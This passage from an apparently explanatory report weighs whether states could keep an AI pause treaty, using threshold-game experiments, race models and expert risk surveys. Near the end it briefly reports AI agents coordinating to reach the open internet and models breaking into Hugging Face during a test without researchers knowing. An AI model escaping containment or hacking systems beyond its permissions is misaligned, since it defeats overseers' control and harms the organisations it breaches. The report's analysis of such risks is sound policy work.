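Narrowing the range to $84–$156 made no difference. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised payments and more than doubled the chance of avoiding disaster, though Hurlstone and colleagues add that it did not do so reliably.

People may also learn from a warning that the danger is closer than they thought. For *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, worth £20, and could pay 0, 2 or 4 tokens in each of ten rounds. If the group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of their remaining tokens. Each of the six versions of the game had 25 groups.

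All 25 groups succeeded when they knew the threshold was 100 tokens, or half the group's money. When they knew it was 150 tokens, or three quarters of their money, 64 per cent succeeded. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence that knowing the threshold may not be enough for groups to avert disaster when doing so is expensive.

Having less to gain, as well as more to pay, may explain why more groups failed at the higher threshold. A player who paid a fair share of the lower threshold kept 20 tokens, while one who paid a fair share of the higher threshold kept 10. If nobody paid and disaster struck, a player kept 4, so success was worth 16 tokens at the lower threshold and only 6 at the higher one. An AI agreement could require large sacrifices, but someone who takes the extinction risk seriously would also think there is a great deal to gain.

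When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 tokens, 28 per cent of groups paid at least 150. Two other sets of groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150, then learned halfway through that it was higher, between 135 and 165 in one set and between 145 and 155 in the other. In the set given the wider range, 28 per cent of groups reached 150 tokens, compared with 36 per cent in the set given the narrower range. Neither result was a statistically significant improvement over the groups that faced the 100 to 200 range from the start.

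The players responded to the warnings by paying significantly more in the second half of the game than groups that had faced the 100 to 200 range from the start. But they had spent the first half preparing for a lower threshold. Five players can pay at most 100 tokens in five rounds, so a group that had paid 50 by the halfway point could reach 150 only if every member paid the maximum in every remaining round.

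This is discouraging for anyone who expects an alarming AI incident to bring governments together. The incident might well persuade them that the danger is near, but come too late for them to do enough about it. Hurlstone and colleagues make a similar point about the climate, where scientists may be able to locate a tipping point precisely only when it is very close.

### What if the loss were far larger?

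Narrowing the range raised the return on a chip, and a bigger loss would do the same. In the 2012 game with a threshold between 100 and 200, a €1 chip returned €0.05 plus one hundredth of the loss. That was €0.20 with the actual loss of €15, and it would be €1, the price of the chip, with a loss of €95. A student who expected the other nine to buy all their chips would then have no reason to buy fewer. The €95 figure comes from putting the parameters of the 2012 game into the formula that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2014, and they never tested a loss that large.

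Still, €95 is only a little over six times what the students stood to lose. The required loss grows in proportion to the width of the range, so a range ten times as wide would need a loss of about €950. Extinction could easily be a greater loss than that, relative to what it takes to prevent it. A government that thought extinction thousands of times worse than restraint would have reason to restrain itself even if doing so lowered the risk by only a fraction of a percentage point. The collapse in the 2012 experiment doesn't prove that threshold uncertainty would defeat an agreement on superintelligence, because the students faced a loss that was moderate compared with what it cost to prevent.

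In 2013, Barrett considered the extreme case in which the expected loss from climate catastrophe has no upper limit, as the economist Martin Weitzman had argued is true under certain assumptions. Barrett points out that each country should then do everything it can to cut emissions, whatever other countries do, and no treaty would be necessary. He considers the assumption behind this too strong. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that it would make the value of a single life infinite, whereas people accept small risks of death every day.

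The €95 calculation also depends on what the others do. One student could buy at most 20 chips, and the risk did not begin to fall until the pool passed 100. If the other nine bought nothing, a student could not reduce the risk and so had no reason to buy a chip, even if a disaster would cost them a million euros. The same is true in the models of Tan and of Abraham and colleagues for a state whose rival is already racing.

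Coordination also depends on how the uncertainty is distributed. In the experiments, every threshold within the range was equally likely and none beyond it was possible, so the students could aim for an upper limit where the risk fell to zero. Barrett finds that even then the opportunities for coordination are very limited. Without such a limit they normally disappear, because extra effort always lowers the risk a little but never eliminates it. Nobody has proposed a level of AI restraint that everyone agrees would be perfectly safe.

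### From students to states

None of the students could lose more than a few tens of euros, and some may not have cared much about losing it. Governments would presumably think harder about the survival of their populations. Each Magdeburg student also made only one decision, after seeing a single round of pledges, while states can bargain for years, start with small commitments, send inspectors and respond to cheating. These are good reasons to expect states to do better than the groups that failed.

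Other differences made cooperation easier for the students than it would be for states. The students could see what everyone had paid, either during the game or at the end, whereas a state may be able to hide a data centre. They also knew that the researchers would take their money if the group fell short, while governments disagree about whether superintelligence would cause a disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that matching the costs and ranges in a game to those that countries face is extremely difficult, so the success rates are not reliable forecasts.

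These games probably differ most from AI in what a player gains by refusing to contribute. A student who bought no chips kept €11 but gained no power over anyone, so the games include neither the advantage of winning a race nor the fear of a rival who has that advantage. They resemble climate change much more than an arms race, and they probably make cooperation on AI look easier than it would be.

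On the other hand, AI restraint mostly means forgoing future gains, while the students had to hand over money they already held. People often find it easier to go without something they never had than to give something up. A government might therefore be more willing to accept a limit on systems that nobody has built than a tax of the same value. The difference would be smaller for companies that have already spent heavily on chips and data centres, and for workers and investors who are counting on the returns.

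The games also let generous players make up for selfish ones. Nearly a third of the students who knew the threshold said they had chosen their payment mainly to cover for partners who might fall short, and this helped several groups exceed 150 chips. Under an AI agreement, extra restraint by some countries might not make up for a single holdout. If so, that country could make the agreement fail, as two Magdeburg students made their groups fail by breaking their pledges.

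## What changes when some members pay more than others?

Extinction would be equally final for every country, but some countries would give up far more than others by pausing AI development. The front-runner would risk losing its lead. According to *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent. The article gives no source for these shares, so they are best read as rough.

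A pause could shorten a lead even if nobody cheated. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a follower six months behind the leader. If only the leader halted, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy. If both paused, the gap in ability would stay fixed, but both would go on adding chips. After two years, the follower would have enough chips to catch up in 5.7 months if it secretly resumed.

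In a pause that froze everyone in place, the laggard would stay second and give up its chance to catch up. In return, the front-runner would stop pulling away.

AI companies would lose the revenue they expect from better models, though the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let them keep selling existing ones. Some have committed large sums. Roussel and colleagues note that in late 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Chipmakers would lose buyers for new chips. A company that already had the best model might do fairly well under a pause, since no competitor could overtake it.

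States without advanced AI would get the same protection from extinction as the United States for a much smaller sacrifice. They would forgo some of AI's benefits, and Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. But these states have no lead to lose, and most lack the computing power to build rival models.

### When the laggard has more reason to cheat

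In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal rivals can maintain a mutual pause if each thinks catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Suppose the other values stay the same, but when both sides make the same choice, the front-runner has an 88 per cent chance of winning and the laggard has 12 per cent. The figures below are calculated from the preprint's formulas and do not appear in the preprint.

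| | Front-runner | Laggard | Equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a safe win if both pause | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Chance of a safe win if it breaks the pause | 82% | 32% | 70% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it breaks the pause | 15% | 6% | 12% |
| How bad catastrophe must be for it to keep a mutual pause | any level | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| How bad catastrophe must be for it to pause while its rival races | 1.4 | 16.4 | 8.9 |

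The front-runner keeps a mutual pause however bad catastrophe would be, because it will probably win anyway and racing would lower its chance of winning safely. The laggard nearly triples its chance of a safe win by cheating, so it keeps the pause only if catastrophe is at least about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If both governments agreed about the danger and considered catastrophe 3 times as bad as a safe win is good, the front-runner would have reason to comply and the laggard would have reason to cheat.

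That level is above 1.4, the point past which the front-runner would hold back even if the laggard raced. The laggard could therefore refuse to sign and still benefit from the front-runner's restraint.

In this model, inequality makes a pause harder to keep when fear is moderate and easier when fear is strong. When the value is above 3.6, the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too, so neither has to trust the other. Equal rivals need trust until the value reaches 8.9. Gan finds that a gap between rivals also gives the leader time to respond to cheating. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

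### When the front-runner has more to lose

In this model, the front-runner is so willing to pause because someone still wins after a mutual pause, and it is usually the front-runner. If a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence, the lead is worth much less.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes in a footnote that a side favoured to win can prefer a race to a mutual pause if the risk of catastrophe is low enough. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Building trust wouldn't resolve it, because the favoured side doesn't want a treaty even if everyone would comply.

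Suppose victory is worth 1, defeat −1, a world without superintelligence 0 and extinction −9. With an 88 per cent chance of winning, the front-runner prefers racing to halting as long as the risk of extinction is below about 7.8 per cent. The laggard, which will probably lose, prefers halting at any level of risk, though it would still be tempted to cheat on the halt if the risk were below 10 per cent. The 7.8 per cent figure is again a calculation from the forum post's assumptions.

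A lead in AI can make a state the most or the least willing member, depending on whether the agreement preserves that lead. A slowdown that kept the ranking intact would suit the front-runner, while a long halt with the same limits for everyone would suit the laggard.

### Experiments with rich and poor players

Researchers have tested unequal costs with the game of Milinski and colleagues, in which six players must jointly pay €120 or risk losing their savings. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) ran their pledge experiment, which used a 50 per cent risk of loss, with both equal and unequal groups. Over the first three rounds, the computer took €6 from each player in the equal groups. In the unequal groups, it took €12 from three players and nothing from the other three, leaving the "poor" with €28 and the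 "rich" with €40.

| Groups that avoided disaster | No communication | Non-binding pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups in each version, these differences could partly be chance, and the behaviour inside the groups is more informative. In successful unequal groups, the rich made up for the computer's choices, and everyone had paid about €20 by the end. In groups that failed, the rich paid an average of €12.83 and the poor €18.17. In their first free choice, the rich paid an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that went on to fail. The poor were unwilling to make up for rich players who held back.

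Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more in the free rounds, so each group's idea of fairness leaned toward its own interest.

Two later experiments found that poorer players often gave a larger share of their money than richer players did. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, ran the game with 324 visitors to a fair in Barcelona. In the unequal groups, players started with between €20 and €60, and the risk of loss was 90 per cent. Every group reached the €120 target, but the poorest players gave about 71 per cent of their money and the richest about 47 per cent. The researchers had promised to spend the €120 on planting trees, which may have made players more generous than they would have been without that promise.

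Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, put 240 people into online groups of four, giving two members £20 each and two £10 each. To reach the £30 target, players had to give half their money on average. Before the game, the researchers asked what rich and poor players ought to pay, and the amounts people thought fair would not have reached the target. During the game, the poor again gave a larger proportion than the rich, and it made little difference whether players had earned their starting money or won it by luck. Governments that each sincerely offered what they considered their fair share of restraint could likewise offer too little in total.

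Players can also differ in how much a disaster would hurt them. Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013), in *Combined inequality in wealth and risk leads to disaster*, found that cooperation collapsed when the poor also faced the greater risk, because the rich then paid proportionally less. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, found no such collapse among 510 students in Germany. In their game, a group that missed the target had a two-thirds chance of disaster. The share of groups that reached the target was 38 per cent when players were identical, 57 per cent when their wealth was unequal, 67 per cent when some would lose 90 per cent of their savings and others 60 per cent, and 59 per cent when wealth was unequal and the poor faced the larger loss. Only the gap between 38 and 67 per cent came close to statistical significance.

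Waichman and colleagues had expected identical players to do best, but their results are evidence against the claim that inequality by itself ruins cooperation. Players with unequal losses still had equal wealth, so an equal split remained an obvious choice, and half of them paid exactly that share in the first round. In successful groups, the players who stood to lose more paid only 52 per cent of the total.

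Extinction would expose every country equally, so it resembles the versions with unequal wealth more than those with unequal losses. A government might still believe it could shift the damage from a smaller AI disaster onto other countries. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but leave it out of their model.

### Disputes over a fair share

In the unequal groups studied by Tavoni and colleagues, every player could gain from a deal, but the players had to choose who would gain most. If nobody paid after the third round, a rich player could expect to keep €20 and a poor player €14. If everyone instead paid €2 a round, each rich player would keep €26 and each poor player €14, so the rich would get the entire benefit. If the rich paid enough to leave everyone with €20, the poor would get the entire benefit. Each pair of one rich and one poor player therefore had €6 to divide,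 and they could lose it by disagreeing over how to split it.

Vicens and colleagues describe three ideas of a fair share, and each has a counterpart in an AI agreement. Suppose the front-runner has 75 units of computing power and the laggard 15, in line with the American and Chinese shares. In the last two columns, which are illustrative, "equal payments" means each state gives up 10 units.

| Rule | Player with €20 pays | Player with €60 pays | Laggard keeps | Front-runner keeps |
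|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | €20 | €20 | 5 | 65 |
| Equal percentages | €10 | €30 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Equal outcomes | €0 | €40 | 15 | 15 |

The players in Barcelona settled between the first two rules, with the poorest paying about €14 and the richest about €28. In Germany, most of the successful groups with unequal wealth chose roughly equal percentages. States would find the choice harder, because computing power is also military power. Cuts of equal size would raise the leader's advantage from 5:1 to 13:1, while equal outcomes would eliminate it. Each side could sincerely argue that the rule it prefers is fair.

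Gan's model suggests that dividing costs unequally could prevent an agreement that both sides would otherwise accept. In his example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so each gains 1.5 by cooperating. Enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country about 0.86. Both still gain overall, so they sign.

That example gives each country half the control over the future. If the front-runner gets 65 per cent and the laggard 35, the laggard gains only 1.32 from the pause. It is also more tempted to cheat, so deterring it takes more monitoring, which costs each side about 1.49. Because this cost exceeds its gain, the laggard refuses and the race goes on, although the front-runner would have gained 1.68 and accepted. Even if the front-runner offered to cover more of the cost, the two countries' combined gains of 3.00 would barely exceed the total cost of 2.98.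 The figures for this unequal split come from applying Gan's formulas to values Gan chose for illustration, without evidence of what states want.

### Holding out

A party can also refuse a deal that it would accept, because the others' fear of failure gives it the power to hold out for better terms. A greater danger gives a group more reason to reach its target, but it also lets one member demand more from the rest. In the game of Milinski and colleagues, nobody had a reason to pay more than a fair share of €20 when the risk was 50 per cent. When the risk was 90 per cent, five players would do better to pay €24 each than to let the group fail, and the sixth could pay nothing and keep €40.

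The sixth player's refusal works only if the others believe it. But they may doubt it, because if they paid €100 together and stopped, the sixth would do best to pay the last €20. A government can make its refusal more believable by pointing to a legislature that would reject the deal. A refusal is also more believable from a government that really is less afraid than the others, so every government has a reason to sound less worried than it is.

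Fear of catastrophe can also weaken a state's threats. In Gan's example, a country that catches its rival cheating does better to resume the race, which is worth 1.0, than to keep waiting, which is worth 0.6. The prospect of this response discourages cheating. But the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent if both countries race and 20 per cent if only one does. Gan sets the value of survival, apart from any control over the future, at 1. If a country put it above 3, it would do better to keep waiting even after discovering the cheating, and a rival that knew this could cheat without fear of retaliation.

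By the same calculation, a country would stop wanting to cheat only if it valued survival at more than 8. If both countries valued it that highly, neither would need to threaten the other. The danger arises when one government is very frightened and the other is less so.

### Costs inside a state

Even if a pause is good for a state as a whole, it may hurt some of the people who decide on it much more than others. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, but they also describe overlapping races among states, companies and researchers, each with their own incentives. An AI company would immediately lose a lot from a pause, while the benefit of lower risk would be spread over everyone alive. The company therefore has a much stronger reason to lobby than any single voter.

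Ministries would disagree as well. An economics ministry would worry about investment, and a defence ministry about letting foreign inspectors into facilities that do military work. Gan's monitoring costs include only resources, not this loss of secrecy, so a defence ministry could oppose an agreement that passed both of his tests.

Leaders may have a personal reason to develop superintelligence quickly. A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that it could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author doubts that government leaders consider this, but thinks that the heads of AI companies might.

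Elections probably matter more. If a president expects superintelligence in eight years but has to leave office in four, a successor will be in charge when either victory or catastrophe comes. A short term in office therefore weakens the fear of extinction and the hope of victory about equally, so the immediate effects of a pause, such as cancelled data centres and falling share prices, weigh more heavily in the decision.

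## Can the risk be measured well enough to bind anyone?

Roussel and colleagues set the risk from a racing state at 15 per cent, partly because many AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A government that put the risk at 1 per cent could reach a very different conclusion about a pause, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. Likelihood is also only one of four things that a government weighing an AI agreement doesn't know:

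- how likely a catastrophe is
- how bad it would be
- at what level of AI capability it becomes possible
- how much the agreement would lower the risk

For compliance, the amount by which an agreement reduces the risk probably matters more than the size of the risk, because a state tempted to cheat has to consider how much its cheating would add to the danger. Public debate is mostly about the size of the risk. Suppose one government puts the risk at 20 per cent and thinks a treaty would lower it to 19, while another puts it at 5 per cent and thinks the treaty would lower it to 1. The second government has four times as much reason to want the treaty kept, although it thinks extinction is less likely.

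That effect depends in turn on the level of capability at which catastrophe becomes possible. A small violation does no harm if that level is far above what the treaty allows, and the treaty comes too late if developers have already passed it. Cooperation also collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments when players didn't know the threshold, while not knowing the size of the loss made no difference. When the catastrophe is extinction, severity is probably the least troublesome unknown. Governments may disagree about how much worse extinction is than defeat by a rival, but no measurement could settle that.

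An agreement might raise the risk. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, imagines that a frightening accident leads to a ban and AI research loses its funding. Someone eventually builds a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself, and people try to control it with outdated methods. He compares this to nuclear power, where accidents cut off research and arguably left countries with older, less safe reactors.

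### The main estimates

The largest surveys come from the Berkeley research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Several large subgroups each answered one of three questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Among researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

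AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the general question had risen from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more.

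Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants that rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants included experts in particular dangers and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert at 3 per cent.

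In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

Several well-known researchers gave their views on the risk in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, though he called the risk from present models low (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that 10 per cent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading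 AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects such percentages and argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites another 10 per cent figure, from more than 270 experts assembled by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. That estimate is for a much smaller disaster.

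| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming rapid progress | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| Hinton, 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | About 10% |
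| MIT group, assuming no further safeguards | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Within five years | 10% |

A minister who heard that experts put the risk at 10 per cent would not know whether they meant human extinction or a very expensive cyberattack.

### Why the estimates differ

Actuaries can estimate the risk of house fires because many houses have burned down. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that none of the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, is informative about whether developers can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

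With no record to constrain them, estimates of the risk depend heavily on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the general question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, whereas the researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. People who go to such events are probably more worried than most.

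Surveys of researchers are also subject to self-selection. Only about 10 per cent of those AI Impacts contacted in 2024 responded, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who know least about AI safety research are also the least concerned. Learning about the research might make people worried, or worried people might seek it out.

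Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about extinction from any advance in AI, and others about extinction because humans fail to control AI. Loss of control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet 51 per cent of those asked about loss of control gave at least a 10 per cent chance, compared with 47 per cent of those asked the broader question. Different people answered each question, so the gap could be due to chance. When researchers had to divide 100 per cent among five possible outcomes of human-level AI, they gave the worst outcome a mean of 9 per cent, little more than half the mean for the broader extinction question.

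Forecasters normally settle disagreements by waiting to see who was right, but they can't do that with extinction. On the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters did about equally well, so their records give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 people who disagreed strongly. The worried participants put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and forecasters to find questions whose answers would change people's minds about the risk. They came up with 75 questions, but forecasters still have to wait for the answers.

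### How much does anyone know?

Grossi shows that a probability of extinction may rest on very little. He starts from a model in which humanity survives if any one of four things happens: technical barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, society bans the research, powerful AI turns out to have harmless goals, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. Someone who knew nothing might give each a 50 per cent chance of happening if the previous ones had not. The probability that none of the four happens is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent.

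But some ways of overseeing powerful AI would rely on other AI being trustworthy, and others amount to a ban, so oversight is less likely to work if trustworthy AI and a ban have already failed. Allowing for this raises the risk from 6.25 per cent to about 10.4 per cent. If there are instead four further ways to survive that nobody has thought of, each with the same 50 per cent chance, the risk falls from 6.25 per cent to 0.39 per cent. Grossi gets both results from the same lack of knowledge, and by coincidence they are very close to the researchers' 10 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

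Economists speak of risk when people know the odds and of uncertainty when they don't. Grossi thinks AI catastrophe involves so much uncertainty that probably nobody can give a sensible number or even a range.

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Two people might both say 25 per cent, one with solid evidence and the other with almost none, because in each case a quarter of the evidence points toward catastrophe and the rest points against it. One reassuring study could completely change the second person's mind. If a rival's fear of extinction rested on so little evidence, a government could not count on that fear to last as long as a treaty.

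### What a lower estimate does to a pause

The model by Roussel and colleagues gives the level of C, the harm from catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, at which two equal rivals would each keep a mutual pause. The table shows how this level changes with the risk from racing. Its figures are calculated from the preprint's formulas, with W = 1, P = 0.5 and σ = 0.1. The preprint does not include the figures for risks of 5 and 1 per cent.

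| Risk if a state races | C needed if the speed gain is fixed (B = 1.5) | C needed if the speed gain shrinks with the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 38 | 3.8 |

The preprint assumes that the speed gain shrinks as the risk falls. A racing state gets ahead by skipping precautions, so if racing adds little risk, it also adds little speed. Under this assumption, the required C never rises above 4, however small the risk. Two governments that both put C at 5 would keep the pause even if one thought the risk was 15 per cent and the other 1 per cent. If the speed gain were fixed, the government that thought the risk was 1 per cent would cheat.

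A fixed gain seems more realistic for a treaty that stops development. A state that secretly continues after its rival has stopped gets ahead no matter how safely it works. If it is then certain to win, and a world without superintelligence is again worth 0.5, then by the same arithmetic the C needed for a mutual halt rises from 2.3 at a 15 per cent risk to 9 at 5 per cent and 49 at 1 per cent. Disagreement about the risk therefore threatens a full halt much more than a careful slowdown.

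Survey results should not go straight into this table, though, because the model's input is the chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, while most survey questions are about the future as a whole. A reader commenting on Hanania's article suggests that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or seriously restrict the technology. Such a forecaster could give a low estimate of extinction and still think a race extremely dangerous. A government that cited that estimate as a reason to refuse a treaty would be arguing in a circle, because the estimate assumes that governments will act.

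### Is uncertainty a reason for caution?

Weitzman's argument about climate catastrophe suggests that ignorance can be a reason for a government to do more now rather than wait for better evidence. With little data, people can't rule out enormous losses, and the probability of a loss may fall more slowly than its size grows. If a loss ten times as large is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much to the expected loss, so the worst cases dominate the decision. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

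Extinction caps the loss to people now alive, and uncertainty about its probability has a similar effect. If a government thinks that advisers who put the risk at 0.1 per cent and advisers who put it at 20 per cent are equally likely to be right, its own estimate should be the average, about 10 per cent. With a fixed speed gain, it should keep a mutual pause if C is at least 2.9. If it were sure that the optimists were right, C would have to be at least 387. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's forum post, argues that it seems unreasonable to be confident that the risk is negligible, or to ignore one that isn't negligible.

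The usual objection is that a tiny chance of a vast loss could then justify almost anything. If extinction is billions of times worse than an ordinary disaster, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it might outweigh everything else a government does. Opponents of a treaty can use the same reasoning, since a ban might backfire, as Grossi describes, or deprive humanity of an AI system that would have stopped a deadly pandemic.

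But a risk of 5 or 10 per cent is not tiny. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent implies about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The objection is stronger against someone who says that every estimate is worthless but still wants a halt, because that person can't say whether a halt would lower the risk.

A government could accept the case for caution and still have no rule to follow. Two governments could both sincerely claim to be careful while one trained a model that the other considered reckless. A treaty could forbid any project with more than a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, but members would have no agreed way to settle arguments over whether a project's risk was 0.5 or 5 per cent.

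### Rules that don't need a probability

A limit on training computation, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, avoids this argument. Members know in advance what it forbids, and a training run is either above the limit or below it, although checking that requires inspection. But computation is only loosely related to danger. Better algorithms make a permitted run more capable every year, and some dangers depend on how people use a model after training it. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, coordinated to reach the open internet, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. A limit on training doesn't restrict how many copies of a model someone runs or whether those copies can communicate.

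Agreeing on a limit makes it possible to tell who has cheated, but it doesn't make cheating less attractive. The Magdeburg students kept their promises when disaster depended on whether they bought 150 chips. Nobody thinks that an AI catastrophe begins at exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, so a state that goes slightly over the limit adds only slightly to the risk.

Capability tests come closer to what people fear. Members could agree to stop if tests show that a model can break into secure computers or help design a virus, without first agreeing on the odds of extinction. But testers can examine a model only after someone has built it, and they may miss some of its abilities. Results can also be hard to interpret. Lohn cites an analysis in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations, and points out that nobody knows how far leaders in a real crisis would defer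 to such advice. Testing can also be dangerous. During one test, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face without the researchers knowing.

Incident counts record actual failures, but a company that searches its records carefully will report more of them than one that doesn't. A treaty that penalised high counts would therefore reward carelessness and secrecy. A low count is also weak evidence about the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. And a serious incident might come too late, as the halfway warnings did in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiments.

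A computing limit is probably the best of these as a binding rule, and governments could agree to tighten or relax it in response to test results and incidents. They could sign it without agreeing on how large the risk is, but each would still have to believe that the limit lowers the risk enough to justify its cost.

### Did the incidents of 2026 narrow the disagreement?

The summer's incidents made the fear of AI catastrophe much more public, but there is little evidence that they brought estimates of the risk closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel before the Hugging Face attack, and the latest AI Impacts answers date from 2024. At least one prominent researcher, Paul Christiano, sounded more alarmed afterwards. He said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers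 reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Researchers were still far apart in early October, when the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 of them, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible and 8 per cent not at all plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small and can't show how many people had changed their minds.

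Such incidents might do little to settle the disagreement about extinction. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent and the median superforecaster said 70 per cent. Superforecasters gave the higher figure even though, in 2022, they had given extinction much lower odds than experts had. If both groups already expect accidents, an accident gives neither much reason to adopt the other's view of extinction. Hubinger's warning also concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so an incident with a present model is only indirect evidence about them.

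## What made states comply with treaties on ozone, climate and disease?

Governments have accepted costs to prevent disasters that nobody could measure exactly. They phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light, and they wiped out smallpox. They have done less well on climate change, and the pandemic agreement they adopted in 2025 is still unfinished. Scientists had warned of mass deaths in all four cases, so fear alone can't explain why some efforts went much better than others.

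### Whose effort decides the outcome?

Barrett sorts global public goods by whose effort determines how much everyone gets. Suppose three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 8. Everyone gets 15 if the good depends on total effort, 2 if it depends on the smallest effort, and 8 if it depends on the largest.

Protecting the ozone layer and the climate depends on countries' total effort, because every tonne of gas adds to the damage wherever it comes from. Eradicating a disease depends on the country with the weakest effort, since a virus that survives there can return to the rest. Defence against asteroids depends on the best single effort, because one country with a good enough rocket could save everybody. AI Impacts (2016) expects that at least one country would find this worth doing even if nobody else paid. Barrett's categories also include common standards, such as those for measuring time,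 which countries follow without much enforcement because each gains by matching the others.

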